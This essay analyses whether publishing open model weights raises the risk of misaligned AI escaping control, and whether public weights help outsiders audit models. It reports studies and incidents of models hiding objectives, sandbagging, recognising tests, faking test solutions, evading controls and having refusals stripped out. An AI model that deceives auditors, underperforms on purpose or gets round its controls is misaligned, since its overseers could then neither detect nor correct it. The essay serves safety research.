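Accidents usually look easier to defend against than misuse. Nobody is trying to defeat the firm's backups, so a precaution that works this year should still work next year. The firm also wants the precaution to succeed, at least if it bears the loss itself. It has less reason to spend money on safety if the agent mainly endangers other people. The Hugging Face incident complicates the fifth step, ease of defence, because those agents searched for ways around the controls although no person had told them to. An analyst who expects such behaviour has to test the defences as a security engineer would, by setting a capable agent against them.

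The last step works unchanged. The assumptions to record include how many firms will run the model themselves, whether they will fine-tune it, and how soon they will install a fix. If the analyst rated the risk low because most firms keep offline backups, a survey could show whether they do.

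## Misalignment that goes undetected before release

The manager who lost her backups meant no harm, but an analyst could still describe her and ask what precautions she took. A misaligned model may do damage even when its operator is careful and the instructions are clear, because the harm comes from a tendency of the model itself. If the developer missed that tendency in testing, nobody knows it is there.

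Undetected misalignment is hard to fit into the first of Kapoor and colleagues' six steps, in which the analyst says who might cause the harm and what resources they have. There is no attacker to describe, and the developer can't describe a tendency it has not noticed. The second step, estimating the existing risk, is also difficult. An analyst of fraud can start from police records, but no known incident meets Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, so there is no past frequency to use. Lesser incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, show that misaligned behaviour happens, but not how often.

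Tse and colleagues separate the source of a threat, such as a misaligned model, from the capabilities that enable it, such as skill at planning or coding. This distinction offers a partial solution when an analyst can't tell whether a model is misaligned. The analyst can assume that it is and work out how much damage its capabilities would allow. This gives an upper limit on the harm but not its probability.

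### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do when people try to make it, while a propensity is how often, in a given kind of situation, the model does it without being asked. A model might falsify a log every time a tester tells it to, but only once in 10,000 ordinary tasks.

Testers can demonstrate a capability with a single success, but they need many trials to show that a propensity is low. If they see no unwanted act in n independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000, so a model given a million such tasks a day might misbehave nearly 1,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from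 real use.

The expected harm from a misaligned model is roughly:

N × o × p × s × D

Here N is the number of tasks people give the model, and o is the share of those tasks that offer an opportunity for some harmful act. The propensity p is the chance that the model takes such an opportunity, s is the chance that nobody stops it in time, and D is the average damage when nobody does. Greater capability tends to raise s and D, because a more capable model is harder to stop and can do more damage.

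If the baseline is a closed release of the same model, p is the same on the first day because the weights are the same. To support a claim about marginal risk, the analyst has to compare the two releases on where people run the model, how quickly they can stop it, and how p changes as they retrain it. If the baseline is a different open model, the analyst has to compare p itself, with enough trials of each model to detect a rare act.

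The availability of a comparable model is also less reassuring for propensity than for capability. A second model that can explain a known hacking technique adds little risk if the first can already explain it. But suppose two models, trained independently, each have a 2% chance of containing a dangerous hidden tendency. The chance that at least one has it is almost 4%, so the second release nearly doubles the risk. The increase is smaller if the developers share data or methods, because their models are then more likely to both have the flaw or both lack it.

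### Closed models can be misaligned too

Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control for lack of evidence that open release makes it worse. A stronger claim is that openness makes no real difference, and one argument for it is that closed models are no better aligned. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, observes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with downloaded models are not undoing a solution that the big companies have found.

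This is a good reason to think that p is about the same for open and closed models. A closed model may even have more dangerous opportunities, since its developer often lets it work on the code and computers that will produce its successor. But the harm could still differ, because a provider can cut off a closed model everywhere. A closed model that escaped its developer's control would also have to copy its weights elsewhere to keep running, while an open model's weights are already on other people's machines.

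Hardware limits the difference, because the largest open models need powerful computers and a runaway agent could not copy itself onto just any laptop. Alexander adds that people who have an open model lack the computing power to improve on it as a leading laboratory could. This makes a small group with a downloaded model less worrying than a large company that loses control of its own research system. Computing power is less of a limit for a wealthy company or a government.

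### How far ahead closed models are

The remaining arguments depend on closed models being ahead of open-weight ones. If the strongest models are closed, dangerous new abilities should appear first in models that their developers can shut down, and those developers can then warn everyone else. The strongest publicly available models are closed, but estimates of their lead range from about two to ten months.

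Raschka uses scores on general tests. For each open model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3, it was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, measures only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

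Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported on the newer GLM-5.3, using a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had found that, between January and May, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in general ability. Mozilla estimated a similar lag in the length of task that models can finish.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability measured | Open models | Lag |
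|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 days on December 3 |

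These figures differ partly because they cover different abilities and different open models. For instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's comparison. The long attacks also require a model to follow a plan over many steps, and AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

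The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. A lag counted to the present day grows until a better open model comes out, while one counted between release dates stays fixed. Kimi's lag, for example, grew from 64 to 93 days although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched changed.

Another difference is what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed model is clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, its estimate of the gap would be six months rather than four.

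Open models tend to trail closed models by more on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months where the questions are public, but by eight to ten months where they are private. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and notes that leading companies do not always release their best models. The true lead of closed models is therefore probably longer than the general scores suggest, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

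None of these measurements covers misalignment or the ability to evade a monitor. Mozilla's estimate is perhaps the most relevant to loss of control, since an agent has to work alone for a long time to get beyond human reach. Mozilla finds that the length of task closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. But the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. This extrapolation is crude, because a single strong closed release could restore the gap.

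### What a few months are worth

Alexander estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months. If closed models are aligned by the time open ones become dangerous, he argues, the closed models will have that long to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. He expects defence to have the advantage even after that. A well-controlled closed model could also help fight off a misaligned model.

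Cybersecurity has a recent precedent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview after announcing it in April. Trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived in August with similar abilities. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its restrictions as useful, but the example shows that defenders can do a lot in a few months.

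After a flaw is found, however, people still have to install the fix. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment with security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Misalignment is also harder to warn about than a hacking ability. If a closed model can break into a certain kind of system, an open one will probably be able to do so within months. Evidence that a closed model deceives its operators is much weaker evidence about an open model from another company, because the tendency may depend on how each was trained. A warning about misalignment is most useful when the two models share training data or methods, or when one was trained to imitate the other.

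The developer also has to notice the problem and disclose it. Alexander himself expects that a superintelligent AI planning to seize power would hide its plan until it was ready, so a lead would give no warning unless somebody found the misalignment first. A company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about what it finds, and developers have no agreed standard for how serious a sign must be before they raise the alarm. Even if one company raises it, others may keep releasing weights. In the Hugging Face case, the first public announcement came about seven weeks after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs. A delay that long would use up most of a 64-day lead, but OpenAI's lead over open models was probably longer than that because the main model in the incident was not yet public.

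The same lead in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the length of task that closed models can finish doubled every two months, a lag of 4.4 months would mean they could finish tasks about 4.6 times as long as open models could, up from 1.74 times. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. He says, without much confidence, that a minor laboratory might release open weights in 2028 that match a closed model of February 2027. By then, he thinks, governments and companies would have an "army of superintelligences" that could find and stop terrorists who used the open model.

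In reply, the essay argues that closed models are not far enough ahead. Worldwide detection would require mass surveillance, which no country could impose on all the others, and early dangers are appearing before any such army exists. This seems right for the present but is less conclusive for a future in which closed models improve much faster. Kokotajlo's example also concerns terrorists rather than a model acting on its own.

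### After the weights are out

If researchers discover a dangerous tendency in an open model six months after its release, the developer cannot recall or patch existing copies, so s stays high for those copies even after the fault is widely known. Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out after release to have crossed one of their red lines, everyone who hosts, adapts or uses it has to respond.

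Operators differ in how much they try to keep control. AI control researchers design monitoring and restrictions that are meant to work even if a model is misaligned, but they generally assume that whoever runs the model wants to use them. *AI Researchers and Executives* argues that a company that secures its own systems does nothing to secure an open model that somebody else runs without precautions. Some operators will not try to keep control at all. In April 2023, an anonymous developer told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but agents were primitive then. When thousands of people run a model, the risk may depend more on the least careful operator than on the average one.

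#### Flaws that pass to derivatives

Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights, so a hidden tendency may carry over. The person fine-tuning the model may rely on the original developer's safety tests and check only whether it performs its new task. A tendency that the original tests missed could then remain undetected. Fine-tuning might also remove the tendency by chance or create a new one. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also became misaligned in unrelated conversations.

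Attempts to remove a flaw may only hide it. In "unlearning", developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues describe how the leading methods tend to obscure the knowledge instead of removing it, and further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone them. Unwanted tendencies may not work the same way, but a developer who has trained one away can't assume that it won't return in derivatives of the model.

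An analyst therefore has to consider many models with different values of p. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release, but the makers of derivatives may have neither the money nor the skill to do so.

#### Abilities that appear later

A model can also gain new abilities after its weights are released. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before methods for training models to reason at length were widely available. By February 2025, researchers had published about 1,000 worked examples, enough to cheaply train a model of that kind to reason at length. Testers could not have measured that ability at release, because nobody outside a few companies yet knew how to bring it out.

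This undermines a common reason for thinking a release is safe, namely that the model can't work alone long enough to escape control. The model may already have an unwanted tendency that becomes dangerous only after someone improves its training or agent software. A developer could judge a release partly by how much computing went into the model and how well it predicts text, because both give some indication of what later methods might draw out. Neither measure shows which dangerous abilities would emerge, so the developer would still have to leave a wide safety margin.

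Upgrading old open models may add little risk while developers keep releasing new ones, because the new models will soon have the same abilities. For example, the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made an upgraded Llama less important. Old weights matter more if releases stop, as they would if a government banned them after a warning. The strongest existing models would stay in circulation, and people could keep improving them and finding new ways to use them.

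Developers can limit this risk by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable protections because further training cannot restore an ability the model never learned. Filtering works less well when a user or a search tool supplies the information later. It is also unclear what developers would filter to prevent loss of control, since planning, coding and persistence, the skills it would require, also make agents useful.

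### No evidence and evidence of none

Tse and colleagues are probably right that nobody has shown that openness worsens loss of control. This is reassuring only to the extent that researchers would have found the effect if it existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that openness raises the risk. If a study with an 80% chance of detecting an increase, and no chance of a false alarm, finds nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 17%. If the study had only a 5% chance of detecting an increase, the estimate should fall only to about 49%.

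Current evidence is closer to the second case. Loss of control in the strict sense has no recorded cases under either form of release, self-hosting hides most lesser incidents, and comparisons of open and closed models mostly measure ability. Tse and colleagues give a reason to expect some added risk. They say that open models widen every category of threat source, including the one that covers misalignment, because public fine-tuning makes behaviour less predictable. This describes a mechanism and doesn't show how large the effect is, but it fits poorly with leaving loss of control off the list.

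People who think openness adds no risk should change their minds if a self-hosted model keeps doing harm for weeks after its developer has found the fault, when a provider hosting the same model could have shut it off. Researchers could study this before it happens by training a harmless but unwanted habit into a model, running it both behind a provider's usual controls and on servers set up like a typical small firm's, and recording how long the habit goes unchecked in each case. They could also fine-tune the model for ordinary jobs and count how many of the resulting models keep the habit.

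People who think openness adds a lot of risk should worry less if providers are no quicker than ordinary operators at stopping the behaviour. They should also worry less if most operators of a popular open model, including those running derivatives, fix a serious fault within weeks. Researchers could check this more easily if developers put identifying marks in their weights to make derivatives traceable, although such marks are harder to preserve once anyone can retrain the model.

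## Whether public weights help or hinder the detection of misalignment

A developer cannot repair the copies of a published model, but publishing the weights lets outsiders look for flaws. If they find misalignment that the developer missed, publication offsets some of the risk it creates. How much it offsets depends on how much more outsiders can learn from the weights than from prompting a closed model.

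### What each level of access permits

A tester who can only send prompts has to rely on behavioural tests, putting the model in many situations and reading its output. Closed providers often hide the model's written reasoning, so the tester may see only the final answer.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model without handing over the weights. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets customers choose the data and training procedure, while the company can still monitor them and revoke access. A tester could use Tinker to draw out an ability that the model does not show when prompted.

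With the full weights, a tester can read the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Steering means adding a pattern to the activations and observing how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, some of which match familiar ideas. The weights also give the tester full control over the input text, including the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

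Some methods for detecting misalignment require more than the finished weights. Testers can search the training data for examples that might have taught the model an unwanted behavior, and they can use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out when the behavior appeared. Open-weight developers rarely publish the training data or the checkpoints.

| Access | Methods it allows | What stays hidden |
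|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Behavioural tests | Internal activity, and often the written reasoning |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Also training that draws out hidden abilities | Internal activity |
| Full weights | Also probes, steering, feature analysis, and comparison of a derivative with its original | How the developer trained the model |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Also data searches and comparison of training stages | The developer's incident reports and internal decisions |

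### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for answers that recommend films. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

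Three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send prompts failed.

The game is good evidence that deep access helps, but weaker evidence that publishing weights does. The only team that worked without the weights also lacked the training data, so either could explain its failure. A typical open-weight release would have supplied the weights but not the data.

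Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which they could repeat many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

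### What weights reveal without the training data

The first game's internal tools also depended partly on the training data, because the researchers had trained their sparse autoencoder on the invented documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B a similar hidden objective and examined it with an autoencoder the company Goodfire had built for the ordinary Llama. One feature was active when the model exploited many different biases, from recommending films to adding needless decimal places. Nobody ran a new game, so it is unclear whether a team would have noticed and understood this feature. Still, Goodfire could build the autoencoder, and others could reuse it, because Llama's weights were public.

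A larger comparison is less favourable to internal tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming tests. Each behaviour was trained in two ways, with demonstrations and with documents describing it, and two methods were used to train the models not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

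The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many text fragments for the target to continue without chat formatting. Internal tools did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against disclosure. One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For the model that faked test solutions, for example, the autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles.

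Sheshadri and colleagues classify text continuation as a black-box method because it does not read activations. But a closed provider may accept only properly formatted chats, whereas anyone with the weights can give the model any text. Public weights could therefore help testers even if tools that read activations add nothing.

Another game tested for sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of auditors who were given five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours with prompts and probes, the auditors identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly judged all three honest models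 to be sandbagging.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two of the five correctly. That was still a poor score, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the honest models, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Real sandbagging may be harder to undo than sandbagging planted with a password. If fine-tuning does undo it, testers could use a fine-tuning service, without public weights.

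The value of internal access is clearer for detecting lies. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to tell lies from honest answers in four open-weight models. They scored the probes by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only text and word probabilities reached 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. Probes also given one internal layer reached 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Adding more layers improved the score by almost nothing for most of the models, so a provider could offer most of this benefit by sharing a single layer.

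### Emergent misalignment

Researchers made a surprising discovery about misalignment in a closed model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers said that AI should enslave people. The effect also appeared in an open-weight Qwen model, though less strongly.

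Open models then made the effect much easier to study. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary laptop. Training on narrow sets of bad advice, such as dangerous medical advice, led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. With access to the weights, researchers could look for the internal changes responsible and try to reverse them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers did similar work on the company's own closed model and identified internal features that drive the effect.

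Researchers therefore needed only a fine-tuning service to discover the problem, and they could explain it with access to weights that weren't public. Publishing weights mainly increased the number of people who could check the result and vary the experiment. This is particularly useful when fine-tuning causes the problem, because thousands of people fine-tune open models and few of them would think to test a coding model on questions about humanity.

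Public weights also help people inspect such derivatives. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. The method needs the weights of both versions, which are available when someone publishes a derivative of an open model.

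### Models that recognise a test

Any behavioural test is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Muse Spark, then a closed model, for Meta before launch. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, states that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed in any model. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often called the scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo, and gave the test as a reason to behave well. Apollo said its results could neither confirm nor rule out that this awareness had caused the model to underperform strategically.

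Meta then searched the model's reasoning on Meta's own alignment tests for any hint that it suspected it was being tested. Such suspicion appeared in an average of 17.6% of samples on public tests and 1.0% on unpublished internal tests. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the internal tests may have been more realistic.

In ten tests, Meta could compare samples in which Muse Spark expressed suspicion that it was being tested with samples in which it did not. Behaviour differed significantly in three of them. One of the three checks whether a model declines to answer questions that have no answer. Muse Spark correctly declined in 86% of the samples in which it expressed suspicion and 56% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious trick question might make a model both more suspicious and more likely to decline. Meta found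 almost no suspicion in its tests for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and concluded that the launch decision could stand.

Apollo made this discovery without public weights, but it needed to see the model's reasoning. Meta could not make a direct comparison with competitors' closed models because it could not see their full reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the text it generates.

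Even a model's full written reasoning can fail to show that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe separated test questions from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7 on at least one layer. Yet a separate AI model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written answers, and a high probe score did not predict which answers would mention a test.

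A score of 0.7 is modest, and the probe may partly detect style, since test questions differ from ordinary conversations in style as well as purpose. But it also seems to measure something related to awareness, because the models mentioned being tested more often when the researchers steered them toward the "evaluator" pattern.

The developer of the Olmo 3 models publishes checkpoints, so Heidari and colleagues could also study how awareness develops, which the final weights alone would not have shown. The distinction between tests and conversations was present before the models had learned to follow instructions. It became much clearer during the first stage of fine-tuning and changed little afterwards.

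Other studies of open models give reasons not to treat evaluation awareness as a single quantity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring it and finds that they barely agree. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with features linked to flattery raised awareness about as much as steering it with features linked to scheming. A model that recognises a test might therefore be trying to please the tester rather than deceive anyone. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling a model that it was not in a test changed its awareness more effectively than steering its activations, so internal tools are not always the best option.

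Realistic tests may help more than either, but they require materials that do not come with the weights, such as real system prompts, tools and codebases. When Anthropic gave its AI auditor these materials, the share of test transcripts that an AI judge mistook for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in one set of coding scenarios. A firm that self-hosts an agent already has such materials, so with enough time and skill it could test the exact model it uses under realistic conditions.

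### Why publication may add little

Most of these experiments used Llama 3.3 70B or smaller models, which are far weaker than Claude Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the most dangerous misalignment first appears in a company's strongest closed model, studying another model's weights may not reveal it. The planted flaws may also be unrealistically easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a network. But a company can apply methods developed on open models to its own closed ones, and flaws in an open model also matter when many people run it.

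The methods also may not transfer well. When Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from the training examples, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra training data usually made this worse, probably because the detectors became too specialised. The score fell even though the models were the same, so a detector built for one model is unlikely to work unchanged on another. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests a further difficulty, since larger models seem to recognise tests by different cues from smaller ones.

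Some discoveries made on open models also apply to closed ones. Thinking Machines credits open weights with showing how shallow refusal training is. Researchers found that they could remove refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's activations, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Others used open models to construct strings of text that also defeated the safeguards of closed models. These results show that research on open models can expose general weaknesses in safeguards against misuse, but they don't show that it will expose a hidden goal.

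Few groups can study the largest models. Heidari and colleagues left two of their six models out of the steering experiments for lack of computing power, the larger of which had only 49 billion parameters. The number of people who download a model is therefore a poor measure of how many examine it. One well-funded group can help many others by publishing its tools, as Goodfire did, but someone still has to pay for new tools when a new model comes out.

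Developers can also train models against published detectors. In Anthropic's original game, two prompting tricks exposed the hidden objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. Both almost always failed on the Llama version after it was trained not to disclose the objective, although that training used neither trick. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that an internal detector can't be trusted to guarantee safety once a model has been trained against it.

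This is a stronger argument for keeping some detectors secret than for keeping weights secret, because a closed developer can also train against a published detector, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders cannot check whether a secret detector works. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general method but keep some test questions private, as Meta did with the tests that Muse Spark showed little sign of recognizing as tests.

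The most serious objection is that outsiders may find a flaw only after release, when each operator has to install the fix. But a warning has some value even without a fix, since a firm can stop using the model or take away its permissions.

### Access for selected auditors

A developer can give auditors the weights without releasing them publicly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of leading companies get at least generous access through prompts, and says they may need weights, activations and permission to fine-tune to give stronger assurance. It also recommends showing them incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs. Auditors with all of this access would see far more than a public release contains. They can also work before release, when the developer can still repair the model or withhold it.

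But selected auditors depend on the developer's terms. Goyal and colleagues report that in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Researchers who download a model need no such agreement. They can spend months on it, follow an unexpected lead and publish a result that embarrasses the developer. Their critics can repeat the experiment on the same weights.

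| | Selected auditors | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can look | A few chosen people | Anyone with enough skill and computing power |
| Training data and records | Available if the developer agrees | Usually unavailable |
| Timing | Can be before release | Mostly after release |
| Independence | Limited by contract | High |
| Repair | Developer can still fix or withhold the model | Each operator has to act |
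| Security | Risk of leaks from auditors | Weights are already public |

A developer can also use the two arrangements in sequence. Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted safety researchers internal access as one stage before an open release. The developer could then fix the problems these researchers find before anyone else has a copy, and the wider public could look for any they missed after the release. This works only if the developer allows enough time for the research and is prepared to halt the release.

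Even complete access does not guarantee that auditors will find misalignment. In 2025, Google DeepMind concluded in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that methods for reading a model's internal activity were very far from providing enough confidence to vouch for its safety. It said that probes and sparse autoencoders provide low confidence. Attempts to trace the full mechanism behind a behaviour gave messy results that often did not match the model's behaviour well. Public weights can make up for the shortage of reliable methods only by allowing more people to work on those methods.

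### Counting detection in a marginal-risk estimate

Detecting a flaw can reduce harm from the model that a developer is about to release or from later ones. For the model itself, the expected benefit depends on the chance that someone finds the flaw, multiplied by the share of the harm that people then prevent. Suppose that a hidden flaw would cause 100 units of harm if nobody ever found it. With a closed release and selected auditors, there is a 30% chance of finding it, and the provider's fix would prevent 90% of the harm, so the expected reduction is 27 units. An open release doubles the chance of finding the flaw to 60%, but enough operators act to prevent only 40% of the harm, so the expected reduction is 24 units, slightly less than with the closed release.

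The result changes if the lessons help with later models. Suppose that five later models will have a similar flaw, each with 100 units of harm at stake, and that research on the published weights raises the chance of catching the flaw in each one before release by ten percentage points. The research then prevents another 50 units of expected harm, far more than the 3 units lost on the first model. But if it raises the chance by only half a point, it prevents 2.5 units, and the release does slightly more harm than good. Nobody has measured this gain, so an analyst who relies on it should publish the break-even point, which is 0.6 percentage points here.

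The benefit of releasing a new model's weights includes only discoveries that selected auditors, or researchers using existing open models, would not have made. If a developer calls a model's added risk small because similar models are already available, it should apply the same standard to the model's value for research. Flaws peculiar to the new model are an exception, because people can find them only by studying that model.

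In Kapoor and colleagues' six steps, the first kind of benefit fits under ease of defence, since finding a flaw helps people defend against it, but no step covers benefits to users of later models. An analyst could list these separately, stating which models should benefit and by when. Subtracting them from the risk of the present release would hide that different people bear the harm and receive the benefit. It would also be a poor way to justify a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

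A developer can sometimes provide the later benefit at much lower risk. AuditBench and the copy of the auditing game both use older, fairly weak models with known flaws, and researchers can download them without anyone releasing the weights of a frontier model. The case for publishing a stronger model therefore depends on what researchers cannot learn from these weaker ones. They could estimate this by repeating the auditing game on models of different strengths, with several matched teams at each of the four levels of access. Unlike the original game, this design would separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

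## The spread of capability to states

Governments can download published weights as easily as auditors and hobbyists can. A government might use a model to attack someone, or to run its army, police or industry better. Kapoor and colleagues' method can assess the attack like any other misuse. Lawful adoption is harder to assess, because it may make the government stronger than its rivals without directly harming anyone.

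### Attackers and adopters

Kapoor and colleagues name state-sponsored attackers in their cybersecurity example, so their method applies directly to a state agency that wants to break into a foreign power company. The added risk will often be smaller than for a lone hacker, because the agency probably has good tools and skilled staff.

An open model would let such an agency avoid monitoring by a developer. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, also treats the case as a sign that hostile states may use closed models even when open ones are available.

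Suppose the same government uses a model to schedule tank repairs. The army intends to become stronger, but its strength is not in itself a harm, so an analyst who follows the first of the six steps literally finds no misuse to name and stops there. Yet faster repairs put more tanks in the field, and a neighbouring country may worry about that more than about a single break-in.

Some projects could involve both adoption and misuse. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports that in March 2025 a Chinese military unit in Anhui Province asked suppliers for a cybersecurity training system that would connect to DeepSeek's models and include "intelligent attack" functions. Training soldiers on such a system is adoption, but the marginal risk method would apply if they later misused it to attack a foreign hospital.

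### What a state gets from the weights

A state that downloads a model avoids the cost of training it. NTIA points out that a government can spend the savings on other technology, and that its engineers can learn from the model's design. Some leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models of similar ability.

The state also gains control of the model. Writing for Meta in September, Kaplan (2025) explained in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* why downloadable models appeal to armed forces. They can fine-tune a model on secret data, run it on classified networks and put versions of it on devices in the field, without sending anything to an outside AI company.

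A closed supplier can also refuse to support a customer's plans. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not exempt the Pentagon from its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

The supplier's government may intervene too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Britain asked for an exemption, and the US refused. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the halt lasted two weeks, after which Anthropic received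 limited permission to release Mythos 5. An order like this cannot disable a model already on a foreign ministry's own servers.

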